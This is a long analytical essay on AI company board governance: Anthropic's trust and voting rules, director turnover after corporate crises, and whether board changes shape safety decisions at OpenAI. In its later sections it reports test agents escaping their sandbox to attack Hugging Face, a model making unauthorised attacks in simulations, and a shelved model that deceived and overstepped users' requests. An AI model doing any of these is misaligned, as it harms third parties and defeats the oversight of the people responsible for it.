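A limit on the trust's power over the designated seat could decide who controls the board. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch story, says that if the trust tries to remove the designated director without alleging misconduct, the nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a staff vote. In such a dispute, the trust has the final say over only three of the seven seats, and the founders also have three. If the designated director sides with the founders, they have four votes, and the staff can stop the trust from removing that director.

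Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on the nominating committee, where she helps decide when employees may overrule the trust. She can serve on it because Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from its usual expectation that independent directors handle nominations. Anthropic is exempt because the trust chooses most of the board.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as their share lasts. He thinks the trust will take over once enough founders have left. The voting rules do let the two groups overrule the trust together, but the founders do not control the employees' votes. Employees might side with the trust if the founders abandoned the company's safety commitments, since many joined because of those commitments.

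The staff vote also gives Anthropic's employees a formal legal version of the power that OpenAI's employees used when they threatened to leave in November 2023. They can settle a dispute over one director without endangering the company. This is an improvement if they care about the mission, but a weakness if they mostly care about the value of their stock. They own Class A shares or hope to, so the concern in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* about staff with a financial stake applies to them too.

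It is less clear who could dissolve the trust. In 2023 Anthropic said that shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agreed, and that the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. The company called this a "failsafe" in case the experiment went wrong. But loops found nothing in the September 2026 charter that would let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes, so loops inferred that any way to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, a private contract.

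If that mechanism survived the listing and counts general votes, the founders' 50.1% would let them block any attempt to use it, but they would need other shareholders' votes to use it themselves. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure takes substantial agreement from several parties. Public investors can't abolish the trust on their own, although that was the main fear before the listing. The more realistic danger is that the founders and large investors would act together to abolish it.

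### Does the trust protect the mission?

Anthropic's argument for the trust is that AI models might harm people who, unlike customers and suppliers, usually can't bargain with the company that makes them. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation lets directors consider those people but doesn't make directors answer to them. The trust adds a shareholder that gains nothing from higher profits and can replace directors who neglect the mission.

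Anthropic expected the trust to intervene only in rare, extreme situations, not in ordinary business, where the company thinks safety and commercial success usually go together. For example, the trust could make sure that Anthropic's leaders had an incentive to check a new model for catastrophic risks before trying to beat competitors to market. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, present the trust as an innovative way to make AI development safer. They are well informed but not neutral, because they helped to design it as Anthropic's lawyers, and Berger and Simmerman's firm also worked on the listing.

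Anthropic defends the founders' share on similar grounds, describing the founders in its filing as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Without that share, public investors could elect three directors who wanted faster releases, and those three would need only one more vote. The argument depends on the founders staying committed to safety while each owns a fortune in Anthropic stock. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces their personal stake but doesn't remove the pressure to keep up with rivals.

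#### Was it too slow?

The trust took about a year to appoint its first director and nearly three to appoint a majority of the board. Kingston noted that even after April 2026, Anthropic still described that majority as something yet to come. When Kreps left, the trust left his seat empty for months while the company prepared for one of the largest listings in history. Loops thought the trust should fill it quickly.

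Anthropic can reply that it kept its promise, since a majority by April 2026 was well within four years of the trust's creation. A careful search also takes time, and a poor director could do more damage than an empty seat. This reply is weaker for 2026 than for the early years, because by then the trustees knew that one vacancy left the trust without a majority. The trust was also short of members. According to Kingston, only Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke remained at one point before Stubbs joined. Three part-time trustees would find it hard to recruit two more trustees and a director at once.

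#### Does it need safety experts?

Anthropic's filing of October 2026 describes the trustees as having expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise", the same four fields as in 2023. By then, no trustee with a safety background under the narrow rule remained. Narasimhan and Liddell, the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, don't have one either. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body and "not an AI safety body". Kingston worries most about the risk that people lose control of AI systems, because Fontaine and Bernanke know more about foreign policy and the economy than about alignment.

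Kingston points out that Bernanke has at least taken the danger seriously enough to endorse a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Trustees choose directors and give advice; they don't run safety tests. Someone who has led a central bank through a financial crisis may be good at judging whether a candidate would stand up to a chief executive. The trustees can also consult Anthropic's many safety researchers.

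But those researchers work for the people the trust is supposed to check. If they told the trustees that a new model was safe, no trustee could easily find a flaw in their reasoning. Stubbs is used to judging technical evidence on national security, which should help, though AI safety is a different field. Adding an experienced alignment researcher would answer most of this criticism, and the trust had a vacant seat.

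#### Is it independent enough to disagree?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the listing, argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could act against shareholders' wishes. The powers disclosed in the 2026 filing partly address this objection. Except for the designated seat, the trust can choose directors whom both the founders and public investors oppose. If all four of its directors agreed, they could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. Unlike Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, the founders could not use their votes to elect a new majority and reinstate him.

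A legal power is less useful if the people who hold it are unlikely to use it. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such important decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in selecting the first trustees might help preserve the mission but also cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Neither the trust nor its directors are publicly known to have overruled Amodei. They may be too deferential, or they may have persuaded him in private or agreed with him. Public conflict is a poor test of whether oversight works, because OpenAI's old board showed its independence by dismissing its chief executive and then lost its seats.

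### What is still private

Before the filing, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque. The filing settled several disputes. Kingston had wondered whether investors had used a supermajority to shrink the trust, but the filing showed that the trust still had five places. It also showed that the trust can elect four directors, that this right doesn't expire, and that employees can intervene over only one of the four.

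In early October 2026, two important contracts were still private. One was the trust agreement, which loops thought might contain further rules for choosing trustees and a way to dissolve the trust. The other was a voting agreement that the trust appeared to have signed, which could commit it to choosing directors in a particular way. Loops expected that the listing might force Anthropic to publish them. Until outsiders can read both, they can't be sure that the trustees are free to vote as they like.

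The trust doesn't have to file public reports, so outsiders don't know whom the trustees considered for Kreps's seat, whether a founder suggested Hastings or Narasimhan, or whether the trustees have ever turned down a candidate Amodei wanted.

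## How boards change after crises in other companies

Four of the six people on OpenAI's board on 16 November 2023 lost their seats within days and never got them back. Directors often leave companies, and more of them leave when a company is in trouble, so judging OpenAI's turnover requires a base rate, the share of directors who leave similar boards over a similar period. Most of the research covers companies that published false accounts, because American regulators keep lists of them.

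### Companies that corrected their accounts

Srinivasan (2005), in *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors*, followed the boards of 409 American companies that restated their earnings between 1997 and 2001. Srinivasan counted only outside directors, those with no other relationship to the company, and recorded who had left within three years. Staggered terms were common, and over three years every seat came up for election at least once.

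The main group was 264 companies that had reported too much profit. Another 69 had reported too little, and 76 made technical changes that implied no mistake, for example after a new accounting ruling. Srinivasan also paired each of the 264 with a company in the same industry that had similar financial performance and had not restated its earnings. In nearly all cases, he chose the company closest in size among those that qualified.

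| Group | Outside directors who left within three years |
|---|---|
| Had overstated profits | 48% |
| Matched companies with no restatement | 33% |
| Had understated profits | 28% |
| Made technical changes | 19% |

Comparing these companies with matched ones more than halves the estimated effect of a restatement on director departures. In the main group, only 14% of outside directors had left in the three years before the restatements, so a simple before-and-after comparison would give an effect of 34 percentage points. The difference from the matched companies is 15 points. About two-thirds of the departures would probably have happened anyway, because these companies were doing badly and boards tend to change when results are poor.

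The 15-point difference may be too low. The restatement itself may have caused some of the poor performance, since share prices fell by an average of 13% in the two days around the announcement. If so, matching companies on performance hides part of the restatement's effect.

A change of chief executive affected directors' departures more than anything else Srinivasan measured, raising a director's chance of leaving by about 20 percentage points. The chief executive changed at 147 of the 264 companies, so the restatement could have affected directors only by leading to the chief executive's departure. To check, Srinivasan looked at 51 pairs in which both companies had changed their chief executive, and directors still left more often at the company that had restated.

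Audit committee members were more likely to leave than other directors only when the error was serious. This makes sense because a small correction may mean the committee caught the mistake.

The directors also lost seats on other listed companies' boards. They held an average of 1.28 such seats before the restatement and 0.97 afterwards, and they lost about twice as many as directors of the matched companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission cited none of them, and shareholders sued only 78 of the 2,016 outside directors in the full sample. Where the terms of a settlement are known, the directors paid nothing themselves.

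Losing seats was therefore the main penalty, though it may not always have been one. Companies rarely explain why a director has left, and some directors may have resigned to protect their reputations or avoid the work of a rescue. The study also had to drop 187 companies that stopped filing reports because they merged or left the stock market. These probably included some of the worst failures, so turnover after the most severe crises may be higher than 48%.

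### Fraud and bankruptcy

There is weaker evidence that directors leave a board after fraud than after an accounting error, even though fraud is more serious. In *Financial fraud, director reputation, and shareholder wealth*, Fich and Shivdasani (2007) found that outside directors of companies facing fraud lawsuits did not leave those boards at an unusual rate. They did lose seats at other companies, especially if the allegations were severe or they had greater responsibility for preventing fraud. Well-governed companies were the most likely to lose these directors, and those companies' share prices tended to rise when the directors left.

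This seems to contradict Srinivasan. One explanation is that a company that restates its earnings has admitted a mistake, while a company facing a lawsuit may deny everything, and pushing out directors could look like an admission of guilt. Timing may also matter, because outside directors tend to leave fraudulent companies at an unusual rate before anyone discovers the fraud, and a count that starts with the lawsuit misses those departures. Whether turnover is "abnormal" also depends on which companies it is compared with. If they are other companies with falling share prices, a lot of departures can still be normal.

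In *Restoring Trust after Fraud*, Farber (2005) compared the boards of a control group with those of 87 companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission had identified as manipulating their accounts. In the year before detection, the 87 companies had fewer outside directors, fewer financial experts on their audit committees and fewer audit committee meetings than the control group. Three years after detection, they had caught up with the control group in their share of outside directors, and their audit committees met more often.

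American companies in general were adding outside directors, so without a control group a researcher could attribute every new one to the scandal. Srinivasan, who read an earlier draft, reports that in that version the fraud companies' boards changed no differently from the control group's, and that the fraud companies still had fewer financial experts four years later. Srinivasan also objects that Farber did not match companies on performance. Fraudulent companies often perform badly, and bad performance changes boards by itself.

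Marciukaityte, Szewczyk and colleagues (2006), in *Governance and Performance Changes after Accusations of Corporate Fraud*, found a similar shift at companies accused of fraud or regulatory violations between 1978 and 2001. After the accusation, the companies raised the share of outsiders on their boards and on the committees that monitor management. Their later profits and share prices were comparable to those of matched companies that had not been accused, but this doesn't show that the new directors were the reason.

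Turnover was highest at companies that could not pay their debts. In a 1990 study of 111 companies that went bankrupt or renegotiated their debts in private, the economist Stuart Gilson found that 54% of directors had left by the end of the process. Srinivasan notes that those who left held a third fewer seats on other boards three years later. The 54% needs a comparison group more than any of the other figures, because a company usually defaults after years of losses, when many directors would have left anyway. Lenders also gain power in a default and may want their own people on the board. Unlike Srinivasan's figures, the 54% doesn't cover a fixed period, because a reorganisation can take a few months or several years.

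### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Boeing is a closer comparison for AI companies than firms whose accounting errors cost investors money, because a dangerous AI model could hurt people who have nothing to do with the company. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a single sensor gave false readings, and flight-control software that relied on it repeatedly pushed the nose down. American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

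Boeing had 13 directors at the time of the first crash. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, was an aerospace engineer. Lawrence Kellner had run Continental Airlines, David Calhoun had run General Electric's aircraft-engine business, and Edmund Giambastiani was a retired admiral who had commanded submarines. Of the other nine, six had led companies in drugs, medical devices, health insurance, general insurance, telecoms equipment and electricity, and three came from politics or diplomacy.

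Shareholders sued Boeing's directors in Delaware for failing to oversee safety. In September 2021 Morgan Zurn, a judge of the state's Court of Chancery, allowed the main claims to go ahead in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. A judge must assume at that stage that the shareholders' allegations are true, so the ruling did not find the directors liable. But the shareholders had obtained many of the board's own papers, which makes their account more believable than an ordinary complaint.

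According to the ruling, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss the subject regularly and had no system requiring managers to report safety problems to it. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks. Employees' warnings reached senior managers but not the directors. The board treated the first crash largely as a problem for the company's reputation, and in February 2019, a month before the second crash, it put off its own investigation until regulators had finished theirs.

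At least three outside directors knew aviation or military equipment well, but the board still had no regular reports on safety. A dataset of directors' backgrounds would not have shown this weakness, which was the one that mattered most to the court.

The two sides settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million. Insurers paid, as they usually did in the cases Srinivasan studied. Boeing also agreed to appoint another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety.

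By then the board had already changed a good deal. It created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019, which Giambastiani chaired. It dismissed Muilenburg that December and replaced him with Calhoun, who had been its lead independent director during both crashes. These directors joined between late 2019 and mid-2021:

- John Richardson, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme
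- Akhil Johri, a former finance chief of the aerospace company United Technologies
- Steve Mollenkopf, an engineer who ran the chip company Qualcomm
- Lynne Doughtie, a former head of the accounting firm KPMG in the United States
- David Joyce, a former head of General Electric's aircraft-engine business
- Stayce Harris, a retired air force general and airline pilot

At least six of Boeing's 12 outside directors from October 2018 had left three years later. That is at least 50%, close to Srinivasan's 48%. One of the six, Kenneth Duberstein, was retiring after more than 20 years on the board, so the crashes can't explain every departure. Comparing Boeing with a similar company would help to separate departures caused by the crashes from ordinary turnover, but Airbus, the only other manufacturer of large airliners on the same scale, has a different legal form and different kinds of shareholders.

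The 737 MAX returned to service in late 2020 and had no fatal crash in the next three years. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and that nobody had put back the four bolts that held it in place. In 2025 it concluded that Boeing had not given its factory workers adequate training, guidance and supervision.

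Most of Boeing's directors had joined after the crashes, and the safety committee was more than four years old. Directors can ask whether the factory follows its own procedures, even though they can't check the bolts themselves. In February 2024, an expert panel that the Federal Aviation Administration had set up on Congress's orders reported that senior managers and other employees had very different views of Boeing's safety culture. A committee that hears mostly from senior managers could easily miss that difference. The failure led to more turnover in Boeing's leadership, and both Calhoun and Kellner, who had become chairman, left their posts in 2024.

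### Nvidia in November 2026

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, announced on 12 November 2026 that its co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive and director. Huang had admitted to an affair, and press reports said that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. The resignation took effect on 11 November, according to secwatch.observer's *Jensen Huang resigns as NVIDIA CEO; CFO Colette Kress named interim CEO* (2026), a summary of the company's stock-market filing. Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, became Nvidia's first board chair, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive.

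On 17 November Jones told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Six days later it voted unanimously to do so, and it also returned his seat on the board. Nvidia said the directors were satisfied with his candour, had received "input from senior levels of the United States government", and were confident that his return posed no risk to national security.

No other director changed. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO*, list ten directors besides Huang, all of whom joined before the crisis, the most recent in July 2026. Nvidia was considering adding or replacing directors but had not begun a formal process by 30 November, according to TecStudio's *Nvidia avalia mudanças no conselho após crise envolvendo Jensen Huang* (2026). It was still only considering the changes on 2 December, as Сизов (2026)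 reported in *Nvidia розглядає «радикальні зміни» у своїй раді директорів*.

Even before the crisis, Nvidia's board changed slowly. Jones and the former venture capitalists Mark Stevens and Tench Coxe joined in 1993, when the company was founded, and Brooke Seawell joined in 1997. The ten directors had served for an average of about 16 years. Nada Kakabadse, a professor of governance whom Huamani and Chan interviewed, thinks that directors stop being independent after about eight years. Stephen Neal, the lead independent director, is chairman emeritus of the law firm that has long worked for Nvidia.

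Nvidia changed its committees instead. It set up a National Security and Export Control Committee made up only of independent directors, which was to hire lawyers with experience in the field. It also began looking for a chief compliance officer, who would report to the committee that nominates directors. A separate investigation into the attempt to target Huang continued. Boeing also started with a new committee and replaced most of its directors later, so Nvidia's board could still have quite different members in 2028.

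Critics thought the directors had given in to political pressure, since President Donald Trump said his intervention had been crucial. Kathleen Day, a specialist in corporate governance at Johns Hopkins University, told Huamani and Chan that shareholders should demand a new board. The directors have a partial defence, because they needed to know whether Huang's return would endanger national security, and the government was better placed to judge that. But this defence doesn't explain why they ruled out his return before they had the answer.

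The board was also in a weak bargaining position. It had no succession plan when Huang resigned, according to Сизов, and Huang repeated after he returned that the company did not need one. This fits Hermalin and Weisbach's model, in which directors without a good successor find it hard to refuse a chief executive who wants to stay.

### How unusual was OpenAI?

Srinivasan's method counts only outside directors, so it leaves out Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who worked for OpenAI and made up half of its board.

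| Board at the start of the crisis | Outside directors | Left | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, October 2018 | 12 | At least 6 (50%) | Three years |
| Nvidia, November 2026 | 10 | 0 | About three weeks |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | 3 | 2 (67%) | Nearly three years |

The 67% is higher than the rate at companies that had overstated their profits, but it means very little with only three directors. If each had a 33% chance of leaving, as at Srinivasan's matched companies, two or more would leave about a quarter of the time. With a 48% chance, that would happen almost half the time. The count of three is also open to dispute. Adam D'Angelo's company does business with OpenAI, so a strict coder would exclude him as a director with a conflict of interest. That would leave only Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, and the rate would be 100%.

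Of all six directors, four left permanently, again 67%. The nearest comparison is Gilson's 54%, which also includes directors who worked for the company. But the companies he studied had run out of money, while investors had been eager to buy OpenAI's shares.

The speed of OpenAI's turnover was more unusual. Toner and McCauley left within five days, under a single agreement. The directors in Srinivasan's study mostly left over the first two years, and Boeing's left one or two at a time, often by not standing for re-election.

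No company is a good match for OpenAI, because it was a nonprofit that controlled a fast-growing business and had no share price to measure its performance. Anthropic is the most similar. Over roughly the same three years, it lost one of its four directors, Luke Muehlhauser, while OpenAI lost four of six. The difference suggests that the crisis removed directors who would otherwise have stayed. But OpenAI's turnover was already high, since Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had left its board earlier in 2023, before any public crisis.

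The bigger difference is that the directors who left OpenAI had tried to remove the chief executive, who then came back. At Boeing and the companies with false accounts, critics blamed the board for failing to restrain management. The chief executive often left too, and new directors could signal that the company would be stricter in future. Adding OpenAI to a dataset like Srinivasan's would record its directors' departures as if they had been too lenient.

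Future directors can therefore draw opposite lessons from such departures. Srinivasan suggests that the risk of losing their seats may encourage directors to watch managers more closely. OpenAI's example, however, may make them warier of confronting a powerful chief executive.

Boards that lost a chief executive and then rehired the same person would give a better base rate. Such cases are rare, and those of OpenAI and Nvidia already differ. OpenAI's directors publicly accused Altman of a lack of candour, and he asked for directors to leave as part of his return. Nvidia's directors accepted Huang's resignation and thanked him for his work, and there is no public sign that he asked for any of them to leave. Directors may find it easier to keep their seats when a chief executive returns if they haven't made an enemy of that person.

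## Does a change of directors change safety decisions?

New directors can affect a company's safety decisions only if those decisions reach them, and at OpenAI many don't. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in OpenAI's published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A group of employees, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence on a model and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders then decide, and they can do so without the group. Afterwards, the directors can ask for reports, review a decision and, if necessary, reverse it.

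### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Carrier Management (2024) reported that its first members included Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and that it could only make recommendations to the full board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was also a member, so he was helping to check his own company's work.

In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become independent, with Zico Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone as the other members. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* pointed out that Altman had left the committee. Taylor had left too. The committee, together with the full board, could now delay a release until OpenAI had addressed safety concerns. It had already reviewed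 the safety tests of o1, a new reasoning model, probably while Altman was still a member.

The 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General added a contract between the nonprofit and OpenAI Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The agreement describes this right as consistent with existing practice, although it sounds stronger than a power to delay, because a release that needs approval can't go ahead while the committee is still deciding. Kolter also told Fortune (2025) that the committee was largely keeping the powers it already had.

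The contract is private, and OpenAI hasn't explained publicly which actions it covers. According to Not For Private Gain, the two attorneys general count everything the committee's members do in that role as a safety and security issue. This definition establishes which rules apply once the committee takes up a matter, but not what employees must bring to it. It's unclear, for example, whether a model that OpenAI uses only internally needs approval.

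The conditions also include little about the members other than the chair. The nonprofit's board can presumably replace those members, and most of its directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. It only has to notify California before making material changes to the committee's authority.

Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. If nobody else has joined or left since late 2025, it has five members, two of whom have a safety background under the narrow rule. Those two need one more vote for a majority on the committee, but four more on the full board of 11. A single appointment can therefore matter much more on the committee than you would expect from the board's overall percentages.

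Winning a vote is of limited use without good information. A Not For Private Gain report written just before Christiano's appointment found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members work part-time. OpenAI Group must give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, but what it has provided is not public.

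Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and EU laws, a third board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, is responsible for overseeing the most serious risks for EU purposes. OpenAI presents major changes to this framework to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", but doesn't say that the committee must approve them. In 2024, OpenAI said the committee would approve a new safety framework for model launches. The two frameworks may be different enough for both statements to be true, but researchers shouldn't assume that the committee approves every safety rule.

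### How other companies' boards compare

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found board-level oversight by a risk committee at only three: OpenAI, the South Korean internet company Naver and, in a weak form, Anthropic. The table shows their scores for Naver and the six companies whose boards people discuss most.

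| Company | Board risk committee | Oversight body outside the board | Risk governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 35% |
| Naver | 90% | 0% | 18% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 49% |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | 0% | 25% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 0% | 16% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% | 12% |

Anthropic got some credit because its board approved the safety policy and received reports on models' abilities and safeguards, although the policy named no risk committee. By October 2026 the board had a two-member safety and risk committee. Anthropic scored high in the next column because the policy entitled its Long-Term Benefit Trust to see a decision to release a model, and the evidence behind it, before the release.

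These scores measure what companies promise in public. A board might oversee safety closely without the company's framework mentioning it, or a company might describe an impressive committee that rarely meets. Frameworks also change. While Stelling and colleagues were writing, Anthropic revised its policy and dropped its promise to pause development even if competitors did not.

In most of the scored frameworks, the chief executive has a lot of discretion over whether to go ahead with a model. If that reflects practice, replacing half of the directors at one of those companies might leave its release decisions unchanged, and a study of the board would examine the wrong people. At Anthropic, under the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decisions and then told the directors and trustees.

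### What the companies decided, and who decided it

The table lists the main safety decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic for which there is some public evidence about who was involved.

| Decision | Who took it | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays two models, before May 2026 | The Safety and Security Committee formally asked for the delays | Which models, when and for how long |
| OpenAI resumes security tests after AI agents crash a server, July 2026 | OpenAI; employees were handling the incident | Whether the committee knew |
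| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | OpenAI | Whether any board or committee voted |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, early September 2026 | The committee reportedly had the final say | Whether it voted or set conditions |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI; its head of safety systems explained the decision | Which person or body decided |
| Anthropic limits the release of Mythos, 2026 | Anthropic; trustees reportedly encouraged the limits | Whether the board voted |

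The two delays are the best public evidence that OpenAI's directors have changed what happened to a model. Kolter described them under oath in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. He added that the committee had delayed other models by asking for more data before its final review, and that it had met no pushback. This could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they strongly wanted to refuse.

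Kolter's testimony also shows how easily a count of safety decisions can miss confidential ones. Six months earlier, he had declined to tell *Fortune* whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. A researcher who coded the public record then would have found no delays. Outsiders learned about the two delays Kolter described in his testimony only because a co-founder had sued.

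The decisions of July 2026 were made much further from the board. Agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, employees responding to suspicious activity had traced it to a test but advised that the company didn't have to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI (2026) said the committee oversaw the investigation that followed, but nobody has said publicly whether the committee had heard about the earlier warnings.

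A part-time committee can't supervise choices that staff make within days. Directors could have influenced these choices mainly by setting a rule in advance, such as an automatic halt to testing whenever a model gets past its restrictions. Release votes wouldn't reflect this influence, so a researcher would also need to know which rules the directors had approved.

OpenAI paused some training that August, as GPT-6 Astra approached the level of hacking ability that the company's Preparedness Framework calls critical. New safety monitoring was expected to add about 20% to the computing power needed during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra within about a week. The committee has the final say on such releases, according to a TechCrunch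 story reprinted by Ammon News.

Approving a model is as much a safety decision as delaying one, so a researcher who recorded only delays could make the committee look stricter than it was. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and tended to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credited OpenAI for the decision but objected that a private company should not be the one to make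 it. Neither article named the person or body that decided. Jain's role as spokesperson makes it more likely that management did, but the committee may also have refused its approval or asked questions that the staff couldn't answer.

The Mythos case is just as unclear. Anthropic's trustees elect directors but have no formal power over releases, so any encouragement from them to limit the release was advice. The company may have taken it because the trustees were persuasive, because they could replace most of the board, or because its managers had already decided to limit the release.

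A board can also influence the decisions staff make on their own. If OpenAI's staff expect the committee to reject a deceptive model, they may withdraw it before the committee meets. A strict committee could then go years without blocking anything, just like one that approves whatever it sees. The number of vetoes is therefore a poor measure of a board's power unless the researcher also knows which models the staff held back and why.

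### Did Christiano's appointment stop GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra shortly before Christiano joined the Foundation's board on 9 September. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra 19 days after he joined. It would be easy to conclude that a safety expert had arrived and OpenAI had become more careful, but that conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The directors' attributes changed.
2. Those attributes affect how directors vote on safety.
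3. The board makes these decisions or can veto them.
4. Nothing else that changed at the same time explains the decision.

The attributes did change. Christiano's appointment doubled the number of directors with a safety background, from one to two.

Christiano's presence on the committee could plausibly affect votes, since he had publicly criticised OpenAI's progress on safety. But research on hospitals and banks shows that experts can make a board either more careful or bolder. No vote on GPT-6.1 Astra is public, and the committee may not have held one. Even if it did, an extra vote against the model would have changed the result only if the other members were closely divided. Christiano could also have persuaded colleagues who would otherwise have approved the model, but only those present would know.

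The committee clearly has the power to stop a release. What is missing is any evidence that it used that power here.

The argument is weakest on other explanations, because a great deal changed at OpenAI in the same few months:

- GPT-6.1 Astra scored worse on tests of deception than the models before it, so the same directors might have released one and rejected the other.
- The attack on Hugging Face had embarrassed the company, and OpenAI had announced stricter safeguards on 18 August, three weeks before Christiano joined.
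- OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved its work on biology and hacking into the groups that build models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. This could have brought warnings closer to the engineers or made them easier to ignore.
- California could now penalise OpenAI for breaking its own published framework.

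Small doubts about each premise can make it unlikely that all of them hold. Suppose someone is certain that the directors changed and thinks each of the other three premises is 70% likely, assuming the ones before it are true. The probability that all of them hold is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If the last premise is only 20% likely, which seems more reasonable in this case, the probability falls to about 10%.

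Losing safety experts does not necessarily make a board careless about safety. After the crisis of November 2023, no OpenAI director had a safety background until Kolter joined in August 2024, yet the board created the Safety and Security Committee during that period. In September 2024, Altman left the committee, Kolter became its chair, and it gained the power to delay models. Because its membership and powers changed together, nobody could tell from the dates alone which change caused any later increase in delays.

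### Why companies appoint the directors they do

Companies choose directors in response to their situation, and the same situation can also affect their decisions. This problem is called endogeneity. A safety incident, for example, might lead a company both to appoint a safety expert and to delay its next model. The appointment and the delay would then occur together even if the expert had no influence.

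Safety decisions can also influence who is appointed to the board. A chief executive who has already decided to slow down may look for directors who will support the decision. Or a company might appoint a respected expert to oversee the greater risks it is about to take. Safety could then get worse after the appointment even if the expert was helping, and a simple before-and-after comparison would make the expert look harmful.

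Different reasons for an appointment should leave different signs:

| Reason for the appointment | Signs to look for | Possible examples |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing to sell shares to the public | Experience in finance or at listed companies, with the appointment before the sale | David Vélez and Robin Vince at OpenAI, Chris Liddell at Anthropic |
| Meeting a legal condition | Someone who fits the wording, shortly before the deadline | Christiano |
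| Ending a conflict of interest | A director without the tie replaces one who has it | Whoever takes Jay Kreps's seat at Anthropic |
| Repairing the company's reputation | A well-known independent figure, soon after bad publicity | Christiano |
| Wanting stricter oversight | An expert who also gets staff, information and authority | Kolter, and perhaps Christiano |

Christiano's appointment shows how hard it is to tell these reasons apart. It came 50 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and 49 days before the deadline for appointing a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. The timing fits the incident and the deadline about equally well. The OpenAI Foundation cited its commitments to the two states, but also said that its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

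The legal condition explains why the seat exists better than it explains why OpenAI chose this person. It did not require knowledge of AI safety, so OpenAI could have recruited a retired executive, who would probably have caused it less trouble. Choosing a prominent critic suggests that OpenAI wanted either his judgment or the credibility of having him. Whether the committee gets its own staff would be the clearest sign of which, because if OpenAI mainly wanted the credibility, it would have little reason to pay for people who could help him find problems.

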